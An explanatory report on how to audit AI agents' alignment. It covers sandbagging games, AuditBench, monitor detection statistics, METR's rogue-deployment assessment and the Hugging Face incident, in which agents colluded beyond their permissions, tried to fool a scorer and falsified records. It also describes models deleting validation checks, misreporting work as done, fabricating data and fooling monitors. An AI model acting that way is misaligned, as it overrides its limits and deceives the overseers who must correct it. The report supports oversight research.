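In one case, some of the models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When it could have the model write users' messages, the model kept writing as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model.

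White-box tools helped with some models. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one version, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box techniques.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

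These rates probably overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. It knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and nine false accusations would ruin an audit report. AuditBench is better suited to comparing tools than to estimating how often an audit would catch a fault.

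### The sandbagging games

The UK's AI Security Institute, working with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic, ran a trial that did count false alarms. In the final game of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging on at least one test. The other three were sound, but they had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious without affecting their scores.

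A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one model correctly. It wrongly flagged all three sound models, and the only model it cleared was a sandbagger.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved with training, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

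Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than proving it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before measuring dangerous abilities, even when no one suspects sandbagging. An outside auditor could ask for the same, but would need permission to train the model as well as question it.

The sandbagging games suggest that auditors need white-box access, even though black-box tools did better in AuditBench. In the games, black-box methods missed a sandbagger and caused many of the false alarms. Probes correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, though odd behavior in the sound models also triggered them. The two games covered ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a general detection rate. Until someone does, it would be unwise to give up white-box access because one small AI investigator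 used it poorly.

Other trials use a similar design to measure a developer's monitoring. The tester knows which actions the monitor should catch, so they can easily recognise each miss. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### How much a clean audit is worth

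A reader of an audit report needs to know how often the auditor finds a fault when there is one. Suppose that before the audit, the coding agent has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault, a guess perhaps based on how often similar models have had one. Suppose also that the auditor wrongly flags 5% of sound models. The table shows the results that a good auditor and a weaker one would get on 1,000 models like this one.

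| Out of 1,000 models | Auditor finds 75% of faults | Auditor finds 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, and the auditor flags it | 150 | 60 |
| Faulty, and the auditor passes it | 50 | 140 |
| Sound, but the auditor flags it | 40 | 40 |
| Sound, and the auditor passes it | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a model with a clean audit is faulty | 50 in 810, or about 6% | 140 in 900, or about 16% |

A clean audit from the better auditor cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. A clean audit from the weaker auditor might read exactly the same, but it lowers the risk only from 20% to about 16%, which would hardly change a sensible customer's decision.

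The reader's initial estimate of the chance of a fault also matters. A reader who put it at 50% before the audit would still put it at about 21% after a clean audit from the better auditor.

A reported fault is informative even when it comes from the weaker auditor. Of the 100 models it flags, 60 are faulty, so a flag raises the chance that a model is faulty from 20% to 60%. This depends on the auditor's low rate of false alarms. If an auditor flagged sound models as often as the blue team did, its flags would give readers almost no information.

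A post from Redwood Research makes the same point about pre-release assessments: a clean result is reassuring only if the assessment reliably catches misalignment. It adds that the model must be unable to evade detection, and that training must not have made bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it. When deletions fell after the developer began penalising them, the coding agent's auditor had to consider whether training had only made them harder to detect.

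Nobody knows the detection rate very well. Three of four attempts succeeded in the trial by Marks and co-authors, a rate of 75%, but with so few attempts the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If the true rate were 19%, a clean audit would lower the 20% risk only to about 18%.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to known-answer trials is that researchers plant the faults, so an auditor who is good at finding them may not be good at finding faults that arise in other ways.

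Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that they gave each model a narrow behaviour through a short period of extra training, which changes a small part of the model and can leave recognisable traces inside it. A fault that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread across more of the model. The coding agent's habit of deleting checks, for example, might be hard to separate from a general tendency to cut corners.

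Such games may also be too hard. In the sandbagging games, the red team deliberately built models to defeat the blue team, which Taylor and colleagues compare to a malicious developer trying to fool an evaluator. A model that picked up sandbagging by accident might reason about it openly, where a monitor could read it. Taylor and colleagues assumed that models could sandbag without such reasoning, which they think is probably too pessimistic for today's systems.

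One response is to plant faults in many different ways and test the auditor on all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues favour this because nobody knows which of their models are most like future ones. A customer could then base the calculation on the auditor's worst result as well as its average.

Researchers can also use faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent surfaced a real oddity of Claude 4, which the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. METR has published MALT, a dataset that includes natural examples of models undermining tests, for instance by reward hacking. A developer could also give an auditor an old checkpoint whose faults came to light only in later use, without revealing them. The faults would be natural, and the developer would already know most of them. But the checkpoint might also have undiscovered faults, so an unexpected finding wouldn't necessarily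 be a false alarm.

Redwood Research suggests testing whether the model is capable of fooling the assessment. If it isn't, the auditor has less reason to worry about deliberate concealment. But the model could sandbag that test too.

None of these replies fully answers the objection. Still, an auditor who has found 15 of 20 varied faults in trials, with one false alarm on 20 sound models, has given readers far more evidence of their ability than one who has never taken part in a trial. Most audit reports don't yet include such results.

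### METR's proposal for an alignment assessment

In October 2026 METR proposed an alignment assessment that would cover much more than whether a model passes certain tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI footnote saying the proposal envisions "a broad survey of misalignment". thezvi adds that METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, with the Hugging Face attack as its example.

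METR had already described in July how outsiders might investigate such incidents, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's approach involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. All three require access to more than the finished model.

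OpenAI's narrower agreement with METR, which covers one training run, gives some idea of how the work would proceed. METR can search the run's records, try experiments to bring out bad behaviour, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

With a fixed test suite, the coding agent's auditor decides beforehand that using a colleague's password is a breach, runs the scenario and reports how often the agent does it. An auditor following METR's approach might instead begin with an odd incident in which the agent deleted a validation check, then ask the engineer about it, look for similar cases in the training records and find the scorer that rewarded them. Only then would it make sense to write a test to measure how often the agent deletes checks.

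The survey can find a fault that nobody listed, but it doesn't produce a score that customers can easily compare between versions. Two competent teams might also follow different leads and find different faults. It is also hard to say when a survey is finished, because it has no set endpoint like the 30,000th run. An auditor could partly address these problems by reporting which records it searched, how much time it spent and how well it has done in known-answer trials. Rerunning the fixed tests would also help, because readers could see whether known faults have returned.

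*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also recommends that embedded evaluators examine model alignment, alongside the monitoring and security of internal agents. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuous assessment suits open-ended searching because a team that leaves after six weeks may find the incident with the validation check but run out of time before it finds the scorer.

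### AI agents as auditors

An auditor who wants to read a million task records, or try every plausible situation several times, will need AI agents to do much of the work. METR and Redwood used them to search the records of the Hugging Face attack. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that the investigators acknowledged limitations and biases in this approach, and argue that the tools themselves need evaluating.

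AuditBench exposed some of their weaknesses. The investigator often didn't use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have made the target continue raw text by itself, it never tried. Tools also distracted it. With Petri transcripts to read, it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the transcripts and questioned the models less. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so an auditor would need to write instructions for other kinds of fault.

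Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries directly described one group of models growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. The tool that adjusted models towards honesty caused a different error. The models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, so the investigator wasted effort on false leads. A person could catch mistakes like these by reading the transcripts as well as the investigator's conclusions.

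Faults that an AI auditor shares with the model it audits are harder to catch. If the coding agent's developer also supplies the auditor, and trained both models on exercises that rewarded deleting checks, the auditor may read a record of the agent deleting a check and mistake it for a sensible repair. Running more copies of the auditor wouldn't help much. Five auditors that each find 30% of faults would together find 83% if their misses were independent, but only 30% if they all missed the same faults.

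An AI used for auditing might also do the job badly on purpose. OpenAI's Astra underperformed on tasks that looked like safety research, which includes looking for faults in another model. Whatever Astra's reason, an auditor who relied on a model like it would get less evidence.

Auditing a model with one from another company reduces the risk that the two share faults. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's public models with their own alignment tests, and Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Some risk remains because developers use similar data and methods, so their models may share some tendencies.

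The auditor can measure what remains by planting breaches, as for any other grader, including a few deleted checks. People should also read a random sample of the records the grader cleared. If 20,000 of the coding agent's cleared records each had the 1 in 2,500 chance of containing a deleted check, a reviewer reading 500 of them would have only about an 18% chance of finding one. A sample of that size can reveal a common blind spot, but for rarer faults the auditor will have to rely mostly on the planted records, which cover only faults that somebody thought to plant.

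## Checking the claims against real use and incidents

The developer's claim is about the million tasks that employees gave the coding agent between April and June, so the records of those tasks are the best check on every earlier test. Nobody wrote the tasks to provoke a failure, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how often tempting situations come up in real work, and the agent has less reason to think it is being tested. If the auditor estimated 1 breach in 20,000 tasks from the tests but finds 1 in 4,000 in the records, the auditor should trust the records.

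Records of real use can still mislead. OpenAI warns that its measurements depend on which failures its monitors can detect and what work the models are given, and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

### How much a quiet monitor proves

Because nobody can read a million records, developers use a monitor, usually another language model, to read an agent's actions and reasoning and flag anything that looks wrong. Suppose the coding agent's monitor catches 60% of breaches and raises no alerts in n tasks. If the agent breaches in a share p of its tasks, the chance of a true alert on any one task is 0.6p. The 3/n bound for clean test runs applies to 0.6p, so the bound on p is 3/(0.6n). For 30,000 tasks without an alert, that is 1 in 6,000. To support the developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs 50,000 tasks without an alert.

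Real monitors also raise false alarms. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that an agent's actions need review and doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed. If the coding agent's monitor wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 1,000, 50,000 tasks produce about 50 false alerts that someone has to read. The auditor should recheck the dismissed alerts, because a reviewer who dismisses a real breach distorts the estimate as much as a monitor that misses one.

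The auditor also has to estimate the 60% catch rate, usually by planting breaches, as with any other grader. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment of this kind, in which agents attempted a side task alongside an ordinary one and another model tried to detect the side task. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a catch rate measured on version 4 of the coding agent may not hold for a more capable version 5.

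The number of planted breaches also affects how many quiet tasks the auditor needs. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 planted breaches, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 50% to 70%. A cautious auditor would use 50% and need 60,000 quiet tasks. If the monitor catches six of ten, the interval starts at about 26%, and the auditor would need about 115,000.

Planted breaches may be easier to spot than natural ones, so it helps to compare the monitor's alerts with breaches that people reported. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* says that OpenAI's monitor, which reviews tens of millions of internal coding sessions, identified every incident that employees had reported and found others they had missed. This is encouraging, but people mostly report breaches that are easy to notice, which are probably easier for a monitor to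 catch too.

### Rare failures and changing work

At a million tasks a quarter, the coding agent completes 50,000 in less than five days. But if the developer promised fewer than 1 serious breach in 10 million tasks, the same monitor would have to detect none in 50 million tasks, which would take more than 12 years. The developer would have replaced the agent many times by then, so real use can't realistically confirm a claim about failures this rare, though it can still refute one.

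The agent's tasks can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent breaches in 1 in 2,000 tasks that involve live systems and 1 in 50,000 others. If 10% of tasks in spring involve live systems, the overall rate is about 1 in 15,000 and the claim holds. If employees come to trust the agent and that share rises to 40% by autumn, the overall rate becomes about 1 in 4,700. The auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of task, so that readers can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. Customers may need their own figures, since OpenAI cautions that its internal use reflects how its researchers work.

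Safeguards create another gap in the records. A blocked attempt still counts as a breach under the auditor's definition, but the record ends at the block. The auditor can't tell whether the agent would have stopped there or gone on to do something worse.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the broadest outside assessment so far of agents in real use inside AI companies. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing.

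METR wrote a private report for each company and published its overall findings in May. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and planned to repeat the assessments periodically instead of waiting for model releases. This approach suits agents used internally, because a model can do a lot of work inside a company without being released.

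METR asked whether internal agents could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own although no human has approved it or knows about it. It also asked how well such a deployment could withstand security and monitoring. METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises what it found:

| Part | Question | Main evidence | Finding |
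|---|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies | Agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an adversary |
| Motive | Might they attempt such actions? | Real incidents, cheating in METR's tests, training incentives and company experiments | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to; METR knew of no egregious bids for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
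| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Details of model architecture, experiments on reasoning and information about monitoring | The best models had to write out their reasoning on hard problems, which made it likely that monitoring could work; existing monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could fail |

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It judged that an active company investigation would have found any deployment of significant scale, and that a high-priority effort to shut down a small one would have succeeded. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

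In judging motive, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on what agents had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents. They came from public documents, private company reports and METR's own tests, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Companies that searched their records more thoroughly would also have had more incidents to report.

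The judgment on opportunity relied heavily on information about the models' architecture, from which METR learned that the most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Anthropic's later arrangement with METR generally excludes such details, which would make the same judgment harder to repeat.

METR acknowledged that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". It gave three main reasons:

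- A company could leave without METR telling anyone, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company started and dropped out.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers only if it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
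- METR held back to preserve its relationships. It sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Participants saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report. METR stands by its conclusions. But a customer choosing between the four companies would learn little from the report about which one controls its agents best, and a company with poor monitoring would be under less pressure to improve.

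### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was clear without an audit that they had exceeded their permissions, but investigators had to work out what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research.

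The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and worked with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Six days was very little time for an incident of this size. METR later spent 11 weeks on a separate study of Anthropic's AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

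How OpenAI selected the transcripts made a large difference. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These can't be used to work out what share of agents joined the attack, because they leave out the agents that didn't join. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main communication channel, whether or not they attacked anything.

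The investigators then checked whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the set covered only a little over 90% of the activity because some transcripts had gaps.

People couldn't read that much text in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for this. The agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made deceptive behaviour look more innocent.

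Sol was also one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught them. They checked what they could by hand, and say that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, but a slower investigation could have left the public without independent evidence for months.

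| Subject | What the investigation established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack | Whether a small number of other models took part |
| Models | About 95% ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | How the research model's training led to this behaviour |
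| Purpose | Agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it | Whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances |
| Concealment | About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, all in small tests | Whether subtler falsification escaped notice |
| Pattern | The attack grew out of a wider effort to cheat on the test | Whether it belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents |

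The finding about purpose corrected a July report in The Decoder that the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the test. The test measured hacking skill, and its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. A developer such as OpenAI that learned only about the theft might have concentrated on hiding the solutions and left the impossible tasks in place.

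OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so the investigators couldn't rerun it in similar situations. That was sensible for containing a dangerous model, but it removed the best way to test an explanation. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The scope also ended on 13 July, although OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date.

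The 3/(0.6n) bound for estimating rates from real use assumes that one task's outcome doesn't affect another's. That assumption failed in this incident because the agents recruited one another. If 700 of the coding agent's million tasks became part of one such event, the rate for the quarter would be about 1 in 1,400, or seven times the limit, even if every other task was clean. An auditor who sampled 50,000 tasks the week before the event might have found nothing wrong.

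Agents that falsify records also undermine the evidence that auditors rely on. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. An auditor of the coding agent should compare its transcripts with a second set of logs that the agent can't alter.

### What earlier assessments had said

Two reports from before the attack contain findings that look relevant now. The Frontier Risk Report, in which OpenAI took part, described agents that routinely overreached on hard tasks. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found an unusual amount of cheating, and was published on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack began on 11 July.

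Neither assessment had predicted the attack, but METR can't fairly be faulted for that, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a model other than Sol, and METR's June evaluation mainly measured how long a task Sol could complete. Hundreds of agents working together may behave in ways that tests of one agent can't reveal. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot.

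It is harder to say whether the attack contradicted the Frontier Risk Report. Hundreds of agents acted together for days without permission, which resembles a rogue deployment, but OpenAI had started the agents itself. METR had said that agents couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation. The attack didn't really test this, because OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

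METR's wording also makes the comparison difficult. "Plausibly" and "highly robust" express uncertainty, but readers can't score them against what happens later. METR could have given a probability instead, such as a 10% chance that agents would act together without permission for more than two days in the next six months. One incident wouldn't have proved that figure right or wrong, but readers could learn from many such forecasts how far to trust METR's judgment.

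### Finding the root cause

On 28 July, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this. METR wants developers to track misbehaviour systematically and to commission deeper investigations of the worst cases, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth.

According to The Decoder, some of METR's questions concern the behaviour itself, such as which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other conditions. The rest concern its causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training exercises had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

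To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, search the training data for similar incidents, read transcripts and interview staff. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. For example, the coding agent deletes 1 in 25 validation checks that block it, and its auditor might suspect the 300 training exercises that rewarded deleting such checks. If a copy trained without those exercises deletes only 1 in 400, they were probably a major cause. If the copy still deletes 1 in 25, the auditor should look for another cause.

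Retraining a large model is expensive, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggests narrower initial investigations to give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was roughly of this narrower kind. Six of its seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed, but none covered how the behaviour arose in training or how to address it.

OpenAI allowed the investigation voluntarily and could set its limits. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted companies to be legally required to submit once an incident is severe enough. Companies could not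 then avoid an investigation by declining to invite anyone, but they might have a reason to classify incidents as less severe, so someone independent would have to check the classification.

### Developers' own incident reports

Outsiders can investigate only the incidents they hear about. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, describes a process for disclosing cases in which models behave in ways the company did not intend. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to publish it.

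Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the most serious incidents can take the longest to reach the public.

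OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company also warned that the six reports do not show how often such behaviour happens.

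Reports like these are useful because they include failures that nobody had thought to test for, but an auditor can't assume they include all the important ones. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. In one, agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed this because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

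That explanation reveals a gap in the rules. The EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki episode doesn't clearly fit either category. The coding agent's auditor should therefore ask for a list of every case that employees flagged, including those the developer chose not to publish. The auditor can compare that list with the monitor's alerts and with complaints from outsiders. If outsiders complained about ten incidents and the developer's list contains only six, the list is incomplete.

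A good incident report gives dates that an auditor can check. OpenAI (2026) described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents acted beyond the intended boundary. The test began on 25 July. The institute detected the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day. An auditor could reasonably ask what happened in the six days between detection and notification.

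The institute also found a possible cause in its own instructions. It had given the agents internet access without telling them what they could and couldn't use it for. An auditor should check whether the coding agent's written permissions have a similar gap.

### From an incident back to the claims

Suppose the auditor has accepted the developer's claim because the monitor raised no alerts in 50,000 of the coding agent's tasks. An employee then notices that the agent deleted a validation check and reported the task as finished. The auditor searches the records of all one million tasks for deleted checks and finds 400 unauthorised deletions, all of which the monitor had misclassified as repairs.

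The limit was fewer than 100 breaches in a million tasks, so the claim was false. The auditor now has several things to do:

1. Apply the definition of a breach that was in force at the time. The developer may want to argue that deleting a check isn't really exceeding permissions, but it should have raised this before the results came in.
2. Correct the published conclusion, and tell the people who relied on it.
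3. Measure the monitor's catch rate again. The auditor had planted many kinds of breach to arrive at 60%, but no deleted checks.
4. Search for related failures, such as the agent loosening a check instead of deleting it.
5. Write fixed tests for the whole family of failures, and keep some of them secret.
6. Review every other claim that relied on the same monitor.

After the developer retrains the agent, the auditor has to restart the count because the earlier tasks were done by a different version. If the monitor catches only 40% of breaches once the planted set includes deleted checks, the auditor will need 75,000 tasks without a confirmed breach to support the same claim. Those tasks should include many in which a validation check blocks the agent. Otherwise, the new version may have no confirmed breaches only because it had fewer chances to fail.

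## Reaching and reporting a conclusion

The coding agent's auditor now has to turn four results into a few sentences that a customer can rely on. No breach occurred in 30,000 test runs, and a monitor raised no alerts in 50,000 tasks. The records of a million tasks show 400 deleted validation checks, and a sample of 30 release files contained five exceptions.

### Weighing evidence that disagrees

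The auditor shouldn't average these results. The records contain 1 breach per 2,500 tasks. At that rate, 30,000 test runs should have produced about 12 breaches, and the chance of seeing none is about 6 in a million. The monitor should have raised about 12 alerts too, because 50,000 tasks would contain about 20 breaches and the auditor believed it caught 60% of them. Chance can't plausibly explain either result, so the auditor has to find out which assumptions were wrong. In this case, the auditor already knows that none of the test scenarios contained a check that blocked the agent, and that the monitor misclassified the deletions as repairs.

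The clean test results and the lack of monitor alerts therefore don't weaken the evidence for the 400 breaches. They are still decent evidence that the agent seldom misbehaves in other ways, such as borrowing a colleague's password.

Some contradictions are real and belong in the report. In its progress report for March to June, METR (2026) describes how its researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. That conclusion depends on models writing out their plans, which readers may forget if the report leaves out the researcher's success. If the report describes only that success, readers will think the monitors are useless.

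Evidence deserves more weight if the developer took no part in selecting it and if it doesn't share a weakness with the other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Four arguments support this claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training these models received, and the company's alignment assessment. According to Anthropic, two of the four make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

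The auditor also has to ask how much the search covered. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which its models had entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. The missed set contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

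That second search is much more reassuring. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search could still have missed a case that left none of those signs or that Claude misjudged.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Finding no failures is different from having evidence that a system works, and accountants report the two differently. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor giving reasonable assurance does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and can then state an opinion on whether the claim is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the claim is wrong.

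For the coding agent, the two might read like this:

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the agent exceeded its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks."
- **Limited assurance:** "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the agent exceeded its permissions in 1 in 10,000 tasks or more."

The first sentence needs at least 30,000 clean runs on tasks that resemble real work, whereas an auditor might write the second after only 3,000 clean runs. A hurried reader could take both as a pass.

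Limited assurance must still be useful, so it also requires a minimum amount of work. Fifty runs without a breach would be too few, because an agent that breached in 1 task in 2,500 would pass 98% of the time.

### Four forms of conclusion

An auditor may find that the claim is wrong, or that the evidence needed to judge it is missing. Either problem can be confined to one part of the claim or be pervasive, meaning it undermines the whole claim. Accountants choose among four forms of conclusion on that basis.

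| Form | When the auditor uses it | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | There is enough evidence, and the claim holds in every respect that matters to readers | "The agent exceeded its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks." |
| Qualified | The claim holds apart from a confined error or gap in the evidence | "Except for one week in May, whose records the developer lost, the agent met the limit." |
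| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that undermines it as a whole | "The agent did not meet the limit. It breached in 1 in 2,500 tasks." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence that could change the conclusion on the whole claim | "The agent recognised most of our tests, and the developer supplied no records of real use. We express no conclusion." |

A gap in the records can be small and still be pervasive. Suppose records are missing for only 2% of tasks, but those are the tasks that employees stopped early, which could contain most of the breaches. The auditor should then issue a disclaimer of opinion.

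A developer that expects an adverse conclusion may prefer a disclaimer, and could get one by withholding evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The auditor would assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable. They compare this to established practice in financial auditing, but it seems to go further, because an accountant who can't get evidence would normally qualify the conclusion, disclaim one or resign.

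Adverse inference removes the incentive to hide things, but it could also lead an auditor to publish a false accusation. Brundage and colleagues would let independent bodies arbitrate such disputes. Until those bodies exist, an auditor could issue a disclaimer that names what the developer refused to hand over and explains why it mattered.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Accountants have two levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI developers. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

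| Level | Typical duration | Access | Scope | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, their written reasoning, and a little non-public information | One system and the decisions about it | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across several teams | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | That the sampled areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
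| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internal workings of all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | In principle, everything the company does | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Everything, including activity the company might hide | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

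The coding agent's release reviews show how the first two levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would read the developer's promise to review every release, perhaps interview the head of safety, and probably believe the promise. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the promise with the release records and could find the nine "minor fixes" that nobody reviewed.

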